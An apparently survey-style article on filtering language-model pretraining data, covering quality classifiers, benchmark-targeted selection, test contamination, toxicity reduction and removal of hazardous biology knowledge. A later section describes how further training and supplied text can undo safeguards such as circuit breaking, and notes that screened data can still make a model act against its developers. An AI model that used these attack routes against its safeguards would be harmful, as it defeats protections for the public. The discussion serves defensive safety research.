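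Larger models cross sooner, so Mohri and colleagues could extrapolate the compute needed to reach the crossing point for each pool size. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four epochs. Both put the crossing point for the full 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs, ten times a forecast they cite for 2030, and 300,000 times the compute for Beam.

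The same assumptions imply very unusual models. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, training on 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs of Common Crawl, while training for four epochs means about 170 trillion parameters. RefinedWeb's share of the pool would be 31 trillion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter in either case. Filtered text was similarly scarce in the small experiments, where the ten-billion-token pool left the one-billion-parameter model with 1.3 filtered tokens per parameter and the smallest pool left it with less than 0.1. The finding is therefore about models that are very large for the amount of filtered text available. A developer with a small pool can reach that situation well below 10³⁰ FLOPs.

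The extrapolation covers only RefinedWeb, which is filtered mostly by rules. Mohri and colleagues tested a quality classifier only on the smallest pool, so they did not estimate when raw Common Crawl would overtake a classifier's selection at full scale. All their models were dense, so every parameter was active for every token, whereas Beam and many other recent models activate only some. They did not use mixture weights, change the data during training, or study post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their text dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the machine-written text that has since spread across the web.

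### Beam's cut-off and repeat schedule

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection chose a cut-off for a real training run. Reflection used its classifier to divide English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size, then tested at different scales how many of the top tiers to keep. Each test sampled the kept tiers evenly and repeated them as needed to fill a fixed budget. Keeping the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, worked best at the smallest scale, while keeping six, or 30%, worked best at the largest scales. The final run would be far larger than any of these tests, so Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45%.

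The best cut-off may have moved because the larger models learned more from the fourth, fifth and sixth tiers, which would fit the capacity explanation, though Reflection did not test this. It seems more likely than an explanation based on repetition. Reflection gave smaller runs a proportionally smaller supply of text and used a constant number of tokens per parameter, so keeping three tiers should have repeated the text about as many times for a small model as for a large one. Under similar conditions, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs barely depends on model size.

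*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) supports shrinking the data supply along with the training run. In experiments on how much of each data source to use, repeating the data as many times in small runs as in the full run corrected the predictions across the model sizes and datasets tested.

Reflection settled on nine tiers and then compared ways of repeating them. The best schedule used the top tier about twice and lower tiers progressively less, averaging about 1.5 passes. It was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the tiers evenly, a gain larger than the 5% that Reflection treats as noise. A graded schedule also did well in the Allen Institute's tests for *Olmo 3*, beating a plain cut-off at every level of repetition tried.

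These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who asked which data is best with unlimited compute, whereas Reflection had a fixed budget. In both cases, the best fraction to retain grew with scale. Beam was also far from the shortage of data that made unfiltered text attractive in the small experiments. Its training set had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, or about 590 per active parameter and 27 per total parameter. With that much filtered text, there was less reason to accept worse pages to avoid repetition.

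The 45% figure covers only text that had survived deduplication and the hand-written rules, so the nine tiers amount to about 7% of the English text Reflection started with. Its tests support a looser cut-off among pages that are already fairly clean, but they provide no evidence about the raw web.

Neither team tried keeping the whole pool and repeating the better documents more often. Mohri and colleagues sampled the unfiltered pool evenly, and sampling evenly was the weaker choice in Beam's tests. If compute ever becomes plentiful enough to justify keeping every page, a scorer could still be useful for deciding how many times to train on each one.

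## What higher benchmark scores consist of

A filter can raise a model's benchmark scores in at least four ways, and a different experiment isolates each.

- **Less noise:** the model reads less garbled or empty text. To measure this, a researcher would remove only the noise and leave the rest of the training set as it was.
- **A different mix:** the model reads more science and less sport, or more tutorials and fewer product pages. Copying the filter's mix with randomly chosen documents shows how much the mix contributes.
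- **Resemblance to tests:** the training text is closer to the tests in subject, wording or form. Selecting text that resembles some tests and then measuring others shows how far the gain carries over.
- **Contamination:** the filter keeps pages that contain the test questions themselves. Removing those pages and training again shows how much of the score depended on them.

These sources overlap, so the shares measured below do not add up to 100%. For instance, keeping more question-and-answer pages changes the mix and also makes the training text more like a test.

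### Copying only the mix

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the mix of topics and formats in web text. They took 200 billion tokens that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, and sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as health or games, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, labelled a sample of pages, and two small classifiers learned to reproduce its labels.

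They then used the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to select the top 29 billion tokens, and counted how much of each selection came from each of the 576 combinations of topic and format. For comparison, they built training sets with the same proportions but picked the documents within each combination at random. One-billion-parameter models trained on these sets gave the following results, where the average covers nine tasks:

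| Training text | MMLU | Average | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30.3 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random documents | 33.2 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| DCLM's mix, random documents | 32.0 | 52.8 | 12.5 |

The mix alone reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU. For DCLM's classifier, the figures were 35% and 56%. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage therefore came from the kinds of page it kept, while DCLM's depended more on which documents it chose within each kind. These percentages are imprecise because they are ratios of small differences. If the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's mix had scored one point lower, the 84% would have been 46%.

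The best mix of training data depends on the benchmark. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of 50-million-parameter models on different mixes and used the results to predict the best mix for MMLU and for HellaSwag. The predicted mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The mix for HellaSwag had more home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all tutorials. The source of the questions probably explains much of this difference. HellaSwag's passages come from the how-to site WikiHow and from video captions, as Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) point out in *GAPERON*, their report on a family of French–English models.

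Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0. When Wettig and colleagues set a mix of topics and formats tuned to HellaSwag and MMLU, and used the classifier only to choose documents within each topic-format combination, HellaSwag rose to 62.5 and MMLU stayed about the same. The drop therefore came mostly from the mix the classifier had selected, and could be corrected without changing the classifier.

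The same experiment puts a rough upper limit on how much removing noise from this corpus could raise scores. With the tuned mix, training on randomly chosen documents gave an average score of 54.6, while training on documents chosen by FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers gave 56.2 and 56.1. Using a classifier to choose documents within each category therefore added about 1.5 points. Some of that gain may come from avoiding misspelled or inaccurate pages, and some from differences in subject and style too fine for the 576 categories to capture. Rules had already removed the most obvious junk, so removing noise would probably matter more in an unfiltered pool.

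### Selecting text that resembles tests

Developers usually try several filters and keep the one with the best benchmark scores, so the benchmarks guide the choice indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment at Apple that made benchmarks the explicit target. The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), works as follows:

1. Take examples from the training portions of the chosen benchmarks, which are separate from the questions used for scoring, and a sample of 10 million web documents.
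2. Convert all of them into embeddings.
3. For each benchmark example, rank the web documents by similarity to it.
4. Score each document by the best rank it achieves for any example.
5. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, and use it to score the whole pool.

Because of step 4, a page very close to a single question about volcanoes can score highly even if it is unlike every other question. This worked much better than rewarding average similarity. The resulting model scored 62.2 on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for the model trained on pages chosen by average similarity. Even the top-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest example (identical embeddings would give 1), so the method was mostly finding related text, not copies of the questions.

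The researchers trained more than 500 models and fitted curves to predict scores from compute. When BETR targeted the ten benchmarks, it was 1.8 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's classifier on one web pool and 2.5 times on another. Compared with no filtering, it was 4.7 times as efficient on both. In the second pool, its advantage over no filtering ranged from 10.4 times on ARC-Easy to 1.8 times on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Targeting may work best when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents, as with the school science in ARC-Easy, and less well when a skill depends on language in general.

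Targeting one benchmark at a time shows how narrow such gains can be. These are scores for seven-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens:

| Target | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 50.8 | 56.9 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| LAMBADA | 26.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 59.9 | 62.3 |

Unfiltered text gave an average of 56.0, so selecting for HellaSwag or LAMBADA alone was worse than not filtering. Selecting for all ten avoided most of these losses, but the ten are themselves a narrow sample of what a model can do. The researchers showed this by assembling 39 other benchmarks and training seven-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens:

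| Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

A developer who looked only at the ten standard benchmarks would have chosen the model that came last on the others. The other two models performed almost identically on both sets of benchmarks, although their selections agreed on only 32% of the top-scoring documents. Quite different text can evidently produce similar scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every good filter should find the same high-quality documents.

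Word frequencies alone can produce the same pattern. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures resemblance as

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share in the training text. The result is lower when the words common in the benchmark are also common in the training text. The researchers kept the 20% of DCLM documents that did most to lower this number for seven benchmarks. In 1.34-billion-parameter models, accuracy on those seven rose by about four points. As they varied the retained fraction, accuracy on the seven rose steadily with resemblance, by about 14 points per bit, while the average on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend. The measure ignores word order, so it cannot separate resemblance in style from a change of subject. Chemistry questions and chemistry articles share a vocabulary.

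The BETR experiments also add to the evidence that larger training runs need looser filters. The researchers compared retained fractions of 3, 10, 30 and 100%. The strictest worked best with little compute, and looser ones overtook it as compute grew. The best percentage to keep followed

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*⁰·²⁵,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOPs. This gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 22% at 10²³. Repetition cannot explain the trend, because the models saw each document only once. Larger models may simply learn more from varied text. Extended to Beam's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, the formula gives 54%, not far from the 45% that Reflection kept. The agreement may be partly luck, since the pools and classifiers differed and the formula assumes that model size and training length grow together. When the researchers kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best fraction rose much more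 slowly.

### Test questions in the training data

A classifier that favours text resembling tests will also favour actual test questions that have leaked onto the web. Godey and colleagues measured this by hiding 35 benchmark questions, each with its answer, among 99,965 documents from FineWeb. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

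DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K document in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not rank them markedly higher than other documents. In general, the classifiers known for producing better benchmark scores ranked these documents higher.

The training labels are a likely explanation. A short question followed by a worked solution closely resembles DCLM's question-and-answer reference set, and FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives high scores to teaching material, which includes exercises. Godey and colleagues asked their grader about accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, none of which specifically favours the question-and-answer form.

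Filtering can make leaked questions a larger share of the training data. Suppose a pool of a million documents contains ten leaked questions, and a filter keeps the top 5%, including all ten. Their share rises from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000, a factor of 20. The share of real leaks may rise less, because they often appear on longer pages with other text, whereas the hidden documents contained only a question and its solution.

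Benchmark questions do leak into training data. Godey and colleagues found the exact text of 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model that used DCLM data. They found only 1% in the training data of its predecessor. Some matches are harmless because the question is generic, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Filtering also may not explain the whole difference, because the two training sets differ in other ways.

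It is harder to show that these leaks raised the scores. OLMo 2 7B was 6.2 points more accurate on the matched questions than on the rest, but the gap was 8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.2 points for an 8B Gaperon model that was not deliberately trained on benchmark data. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into all three models' training data.

Removing the suspect text and training again is a better test. In the BETR experiments, removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score only from 62.5 to 62.3. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports a similar check on selection by word frequency. After the researchers removed flagged documents, selected again and retrained, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained. In both cases, most of the benefit of choosing text that resembles the tests did not depend on copied questions.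 But both checks relied on matching runs of words, so they would have missed paraphrased questions.

Godey and colleagues also deliberately contaminated their own models by mixing the test sets of popular benchmarks, answers included, with ordinary training data in a final training stage of 100 billion tokens. Larger models gained much more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on English tests hardly changed, while MMLU scores rose from 52.0 to 64.9 in the eight-billion-parameter model and from 52.2 to 79.8 in the 24-billion-parameter model, which still got a fifth of the questions wrong.

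The eight-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen2 7B, a strong open model of similar size, only when test data made up 16% of its training mix, far more than an accidental leak would add. Leaks may matter more earlier in training, since Godey and colleagues cite work in which early contamination led to complete memorisation.

Contamination also lowered some of the ratings that a larger language model gave the models' continuations of short stories. As the share of test data rose to 50%, ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, while ratings for grammar stayed roughly the same.

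### Gains on other tests and other text

Filtering can also raise scores on tests that played no part in the selection, so resemblance to tests does not account for all of its benefit. When BETR targeted the 39 other benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points higher on the ten standard ones than a model trained on unfiltered text. Targeting the ten directly raised the score by 3.2 points, so about half the gain remained when they were not the target. Increasing the number of target benchmarks from one to five did not improve scores on the standard tests, but adding more after that did.

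The mix tuned by Wettig and colleagues transferred even better, raising scores by an average of 2.5 points on its two target benchmarks and 3.2 points on the seven others. The largest improvement, 7.5 points, was on ARC-Easy. This transfer is good evidence against memorisation of particular questions, but weaker evidence of a broad improvement, because most of the benchmarks test similar general knowledge or common sense.

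Success on an unseen test is not conclusive either, because the deliberately contaminated models also improved on one. Their training data included no questions from CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, yet the eight-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 39.4 to as much as 56.3. Scores on three other unseen tests changed little. The model may have learned relevant facts from the medical questions in other benchmarks, or become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

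Loss on ordinary text doesn't depend on test format. Filtering with Reflection's classifier lowered loss on Beam's web validation text. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier lowered loss on scientific papers and code but raised it on Reddit posts and general web pages.

Text written after training is an even better test, because no filter could have selected it. Godey and colleagues had models continue the openings of arXiv abstracts published after all the models' training data ended. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as judge, rated the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which both scored much higher on MMLU. This suggests that benchmarks don't fully measure a model's ability to write scientific prose. It is weaker evidence about filters, because the models also differed in their other data and training. The judge may also have been biased, since a model from the same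 Llama family had supplied the labels for Gaperon's quality classifier.

### Whether small trial runs pick the right filter

Small trial models can favour the wrong filter even when the benchmarks are sound. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better one-billion-parameter model, their target size. They reported an 80% success rate, which means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 pairs of datasets they compared.

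The reliability of small trial runs depended strongly on the benchmark. ARC-Easy scores ranked datasets consistently even for models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, while HellaSwag needed much larger trial runs and BoolQ was almost useless at any size below the target. Small trials therefore give the clearest signals on ARC and MMLU, the same tests on which educational filters do best. A developer who relies on small trials may unintentionally choose a filter suited to those tests.

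A small model may get nearly every programming problem wrong with any training set, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still show which set is better. Using this probability instead of accuracy raised the reliability of comparisons on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. It did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting curves across several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than simply ranking the datasets at one size. Curve fitting should in principle reveal when one dataset will overtake another, which a trial at one size cannot do.

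The learning rate adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues found that when small models were trained at standard learning rates, their rankings of datasets had a rank correlation below 0.75 with those of tuned larger models. Choosing the dataset that looked best on the small models could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25.

Their remedy is to use a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. A dataset's rank then depends mainly on how closely it matches the validation text, as measured through the model. The trial can reliably predict which dataset will give the lowest loss on that text, but if the text is unrepresentative, that dataset may not be the best one for the developer's purpose.

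A lower learning rate also cannot show how the best cut-off changes with compute. In the BETR experiments, a trial at 10²⁰ FLOPs would have favoured keeping 3% of the text, although 30% was the best of the tested fractions for a run of 10²³. Small trials were more reliable for choosing between two scorers at the same cut-off. BETR's lead over DCLM's classifier persisted from 10¹⁹ FLOPs to 6 × 10²², the largest run in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. That run used about 55 times less compute than Beam.

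## Filtering to keep something out of a model

Developers can also filter training data to make a model worse at one thing on purpose. They train a classifier to recognise unwanted text, such as abuse or information useful for making weapons, and discard the documents it flags. They aim to weaken one ability while leaving related ones intact, so researchers have to measure both.

Filtering can target a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, and so far it has worked much better against knowledge. A model learns the details of a specialised laboratory technique, for example, mainly from the few documents that describe them. Insulting people is a behaviour, and a model that has learned ordinary English already has most of the words it needs to do it.

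This kind of filtering is common but often limited in scope. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text. Reflection plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

### Toxic language

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered for toxicity or quality. The toxicity scores came from the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that looks for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. The quality classifier was the one Google had used for its PaLM model, with Wikipedia, books and selected websites as its reference set. The table shows the average change in question-answering scores relative to no filtering:

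| Text removed | Retained fraction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Strict toxicity filters made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples. That is a drawback for a model that will moderate a forum. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data with the least toxic text removed.

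Removing low-quality text improved the models' question answering and recognition of toxicity, but also made them produce more toxic text. One reason may be that toxic text is often well written. Books, for example, scored high on quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output.

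A quality filter that removed 27% of the text raised question-answering scores, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered them. Longpre and colleagues caution that toxicity filters may have lowered scores simply by leaving less text, but the amount of text alone cannot explain both results.

These results would matter less if later training could remove toxic behaviour anyway. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text makes that correction easier. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, with varying amounts of added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

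- **Prompting:** an instruction to be respectful.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples of good answers.
- **DPO:** further training on pairs of answers, to make the preferred one more likely.
- **Steering:** finding the patterns of internal activity that go with toxic text, and shifting the model away from them as it writes.

The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, for a model trained only on C4 and one trained with 10% 4chan text:

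| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but it was less toxic after every correction.

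Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to a model having more concepts to represent than separate internal dimensions. A concept that is rare in training shares its dimensions with others, so a correction aimed at it also disturbs them. More examples give the concept a more distinct representation. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model.

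Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general ability, raising its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65 and still left the model less toxic than the clean model with weak steering. The best share of 4chan text was usually around 10%, but this probably depends on the model and the data. Because the 4chan text was added to the C4 text, those models also trained on more text overall. The benefit depends entirely on the later correction, without which adding 4chan text would only have made the model more toxic.

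### Penalising toxic tokens

Text that looks toxic to a classifier may not be the text that makes a model toxic. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) therefore used influence functions to estimate how much each document raised the probability of toxic continuations. They removed the most influential documents from a billion-token training set and retrained a 160-million-parameter model.

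Filtering out high-scoring documents worked poorly. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third, but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21% and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%. A document of several thousand tokens may contain only a few toxic ones, and many documents scored high because of punctuation or common words such as "the".

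The method they developed instead, IF-Guide, works on tokens:

1. For each token, estimate its influence on toxic examples and subtract its influence on harmless ones.
2. Rank the documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high those scores are.
3. Working down the ranking, select the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
4. Train on the whole corpus, but reverse the sign of the loss on the selected tokens, so that the model learns to make them less likely.

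To measure toxicity, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, from 0 to 1, and averaged over the prompts. These are the results for one-billion-parameter models:

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.585 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Documents with banned words removed | 0.458 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
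| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier removed | 0.375 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it was the only one of the three that raised perplexity. At 160 million parameters, it cut toxicity by a similar factor and raised perplexity only from 25.8 to 26.8. Coalson and colleagues suspect that perplexity rose more in the larger models because they had too little training data, and expect the method to work better at full scale.

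IF-Guide penalises the tokens it selects, whereas the filters only remove text, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from selecting tokens instead of documents. In effect, IF-Guide keeps the toxic text as an example of what not to write, so its success fits Li, Chen and colleagues' view that exposure to toxic text can be useful.

### Hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that exposure helps with behaviours, which do not require precise information, but not with scientific facts that a model learns from a few documents. They tested filtering on biology that could be relevant to weapons and measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of relatively harmless knowledge related to such weapons.

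The filter has two stages. The first is a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document containing at least two of the terms goes to the second stage, a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts. Only 8.4% of pretraining documents reached the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructions and specialised text. For one filtered model, they removed every document the term list flagged. For the other, they did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, then used both the term list and the classifier for the last 50 billion. In that last part, they removed 5.0% of documents with the classifier and 9.4% without it.

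Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For a second version of the test, they had the model score each answer without being given the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

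Filtering matters especially for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can train them further and undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text on the relevant biology, over ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even training only on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid its effect.

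This resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including a fastText classifier, a list of names, a prompted language model, and a smaller model trained on labelled examples. Another method used perplexity to flag a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did.

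The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the smaller trained model. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the smaller model alone or added Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter did not reduce harmful knowledge, and slightly increased the score on the harmful test. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic test documents.

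With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. However, the unfiltered model's score was already close to chance, which left little room to measure an effect. The researchers also did not test whether further training could restore the knowledge.

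Other developers have disclosed less. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data (quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements from several leading developers and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

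### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page. For instance, an article about a greenhouse may mention in one sentence that sterile growing conditions reduce the risk of *E. coli*. A filter meant to remove medical text would have to either let that sentence through or drop the whole article.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether it is better to filter individual tokens than whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models small enough for their budget learn too little about actual dangerous subjects for the effect to be measurable.

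Single tokens are hard to label because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker signal, so it could cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter".

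They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It has 224 million parameters and reads the text on both sides of each token. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for a similar classifier of whole documents. The tasks are different, so the higher score does not mean that document filtering works better.

They filtered the tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

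Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown in compute. A slowdown of 30 means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with a thirtieth of the training compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

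The 7,000-fold slowdown appears to rely on extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model trained, which makes the figure less certain. Training tokens grew roughly in proportion to model size, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. However, the advantage over document filtering is much too large to result from extrapolation error.

After the largest models were trained further on questions and answers, the filtered ones scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. When the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, a language model judge rated the token-filtered models' answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

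Token filtering was also more precise than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of tokens removed. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology.

Further training on medical text could still restore the missing ability, but this took more text after filtering than after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, and the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. As models grew, the text needed for recovery fell relative to pretraining compute for every method, and it fell fastest for RMU.

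Token filtering avoided the main drawback of toxicity filtering. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

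A model may be able to recognise a subject missing from its training data simply because the words are unfamiliar. Insults are harder to recognise, because the model will have seen most of their words in harmless sentences. This difference supports the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. But filtering also limits what the developer can control. The filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be difficult to teach them different rules for the two.

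### What a filter can miss

Even an accurate classifier can miss a lot of hazardous text. Suppose 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is hazardous and a filter catches 95% of it. The 5% it misses is 500 million tokens, more than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology.

Rathi and Radford randomly swapped some of their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to discard more text. This removes more of the unwanted subject, but it also raises the loss on everything else, so reaching the same general ability takes a larger model. Token classifiers trained on labels from a weaker classifier became more accurate than that classifier, but document classifiers did not.

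The trend with scale could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. As early as 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

A model may also infer a fact from documents that never state it, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments with removed sentences. A classifier that detects a subject will miss text that indirectly helps a model with that subject. Rathi and Radford propose using influence scores to find such text, although Coalson and colleagues' results suggest that scoring whole documents this way would be too imprecise.

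Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

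How much this matters depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could look it up without the model. They also suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by leaving sensitive facts out of the model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database that contains them.

Screening data for dangerous subjects does not guarantee good behaviour either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions.

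Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a legitimate need for it, such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which trains on the sensitive text but confines what the model learns about each subject to a separate module. In experiments on seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering out the text, and was about as hard to reverse. General performance did not suffer. A developer could use GRAM to produce a restricted model and a complete one from a single training run, whereas filtering would normally require two.

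## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters also remove writing that their developers did not mean to exclude. How people write depends partly on where they live, what work they do and whom they are addressing, so a filter that gives higher scores to one style or set of subjects will discard more text from some groups than from others. Several teams have looked for these differences by running filters on text whose author, place of origin or dialect they could at least roughly identify.

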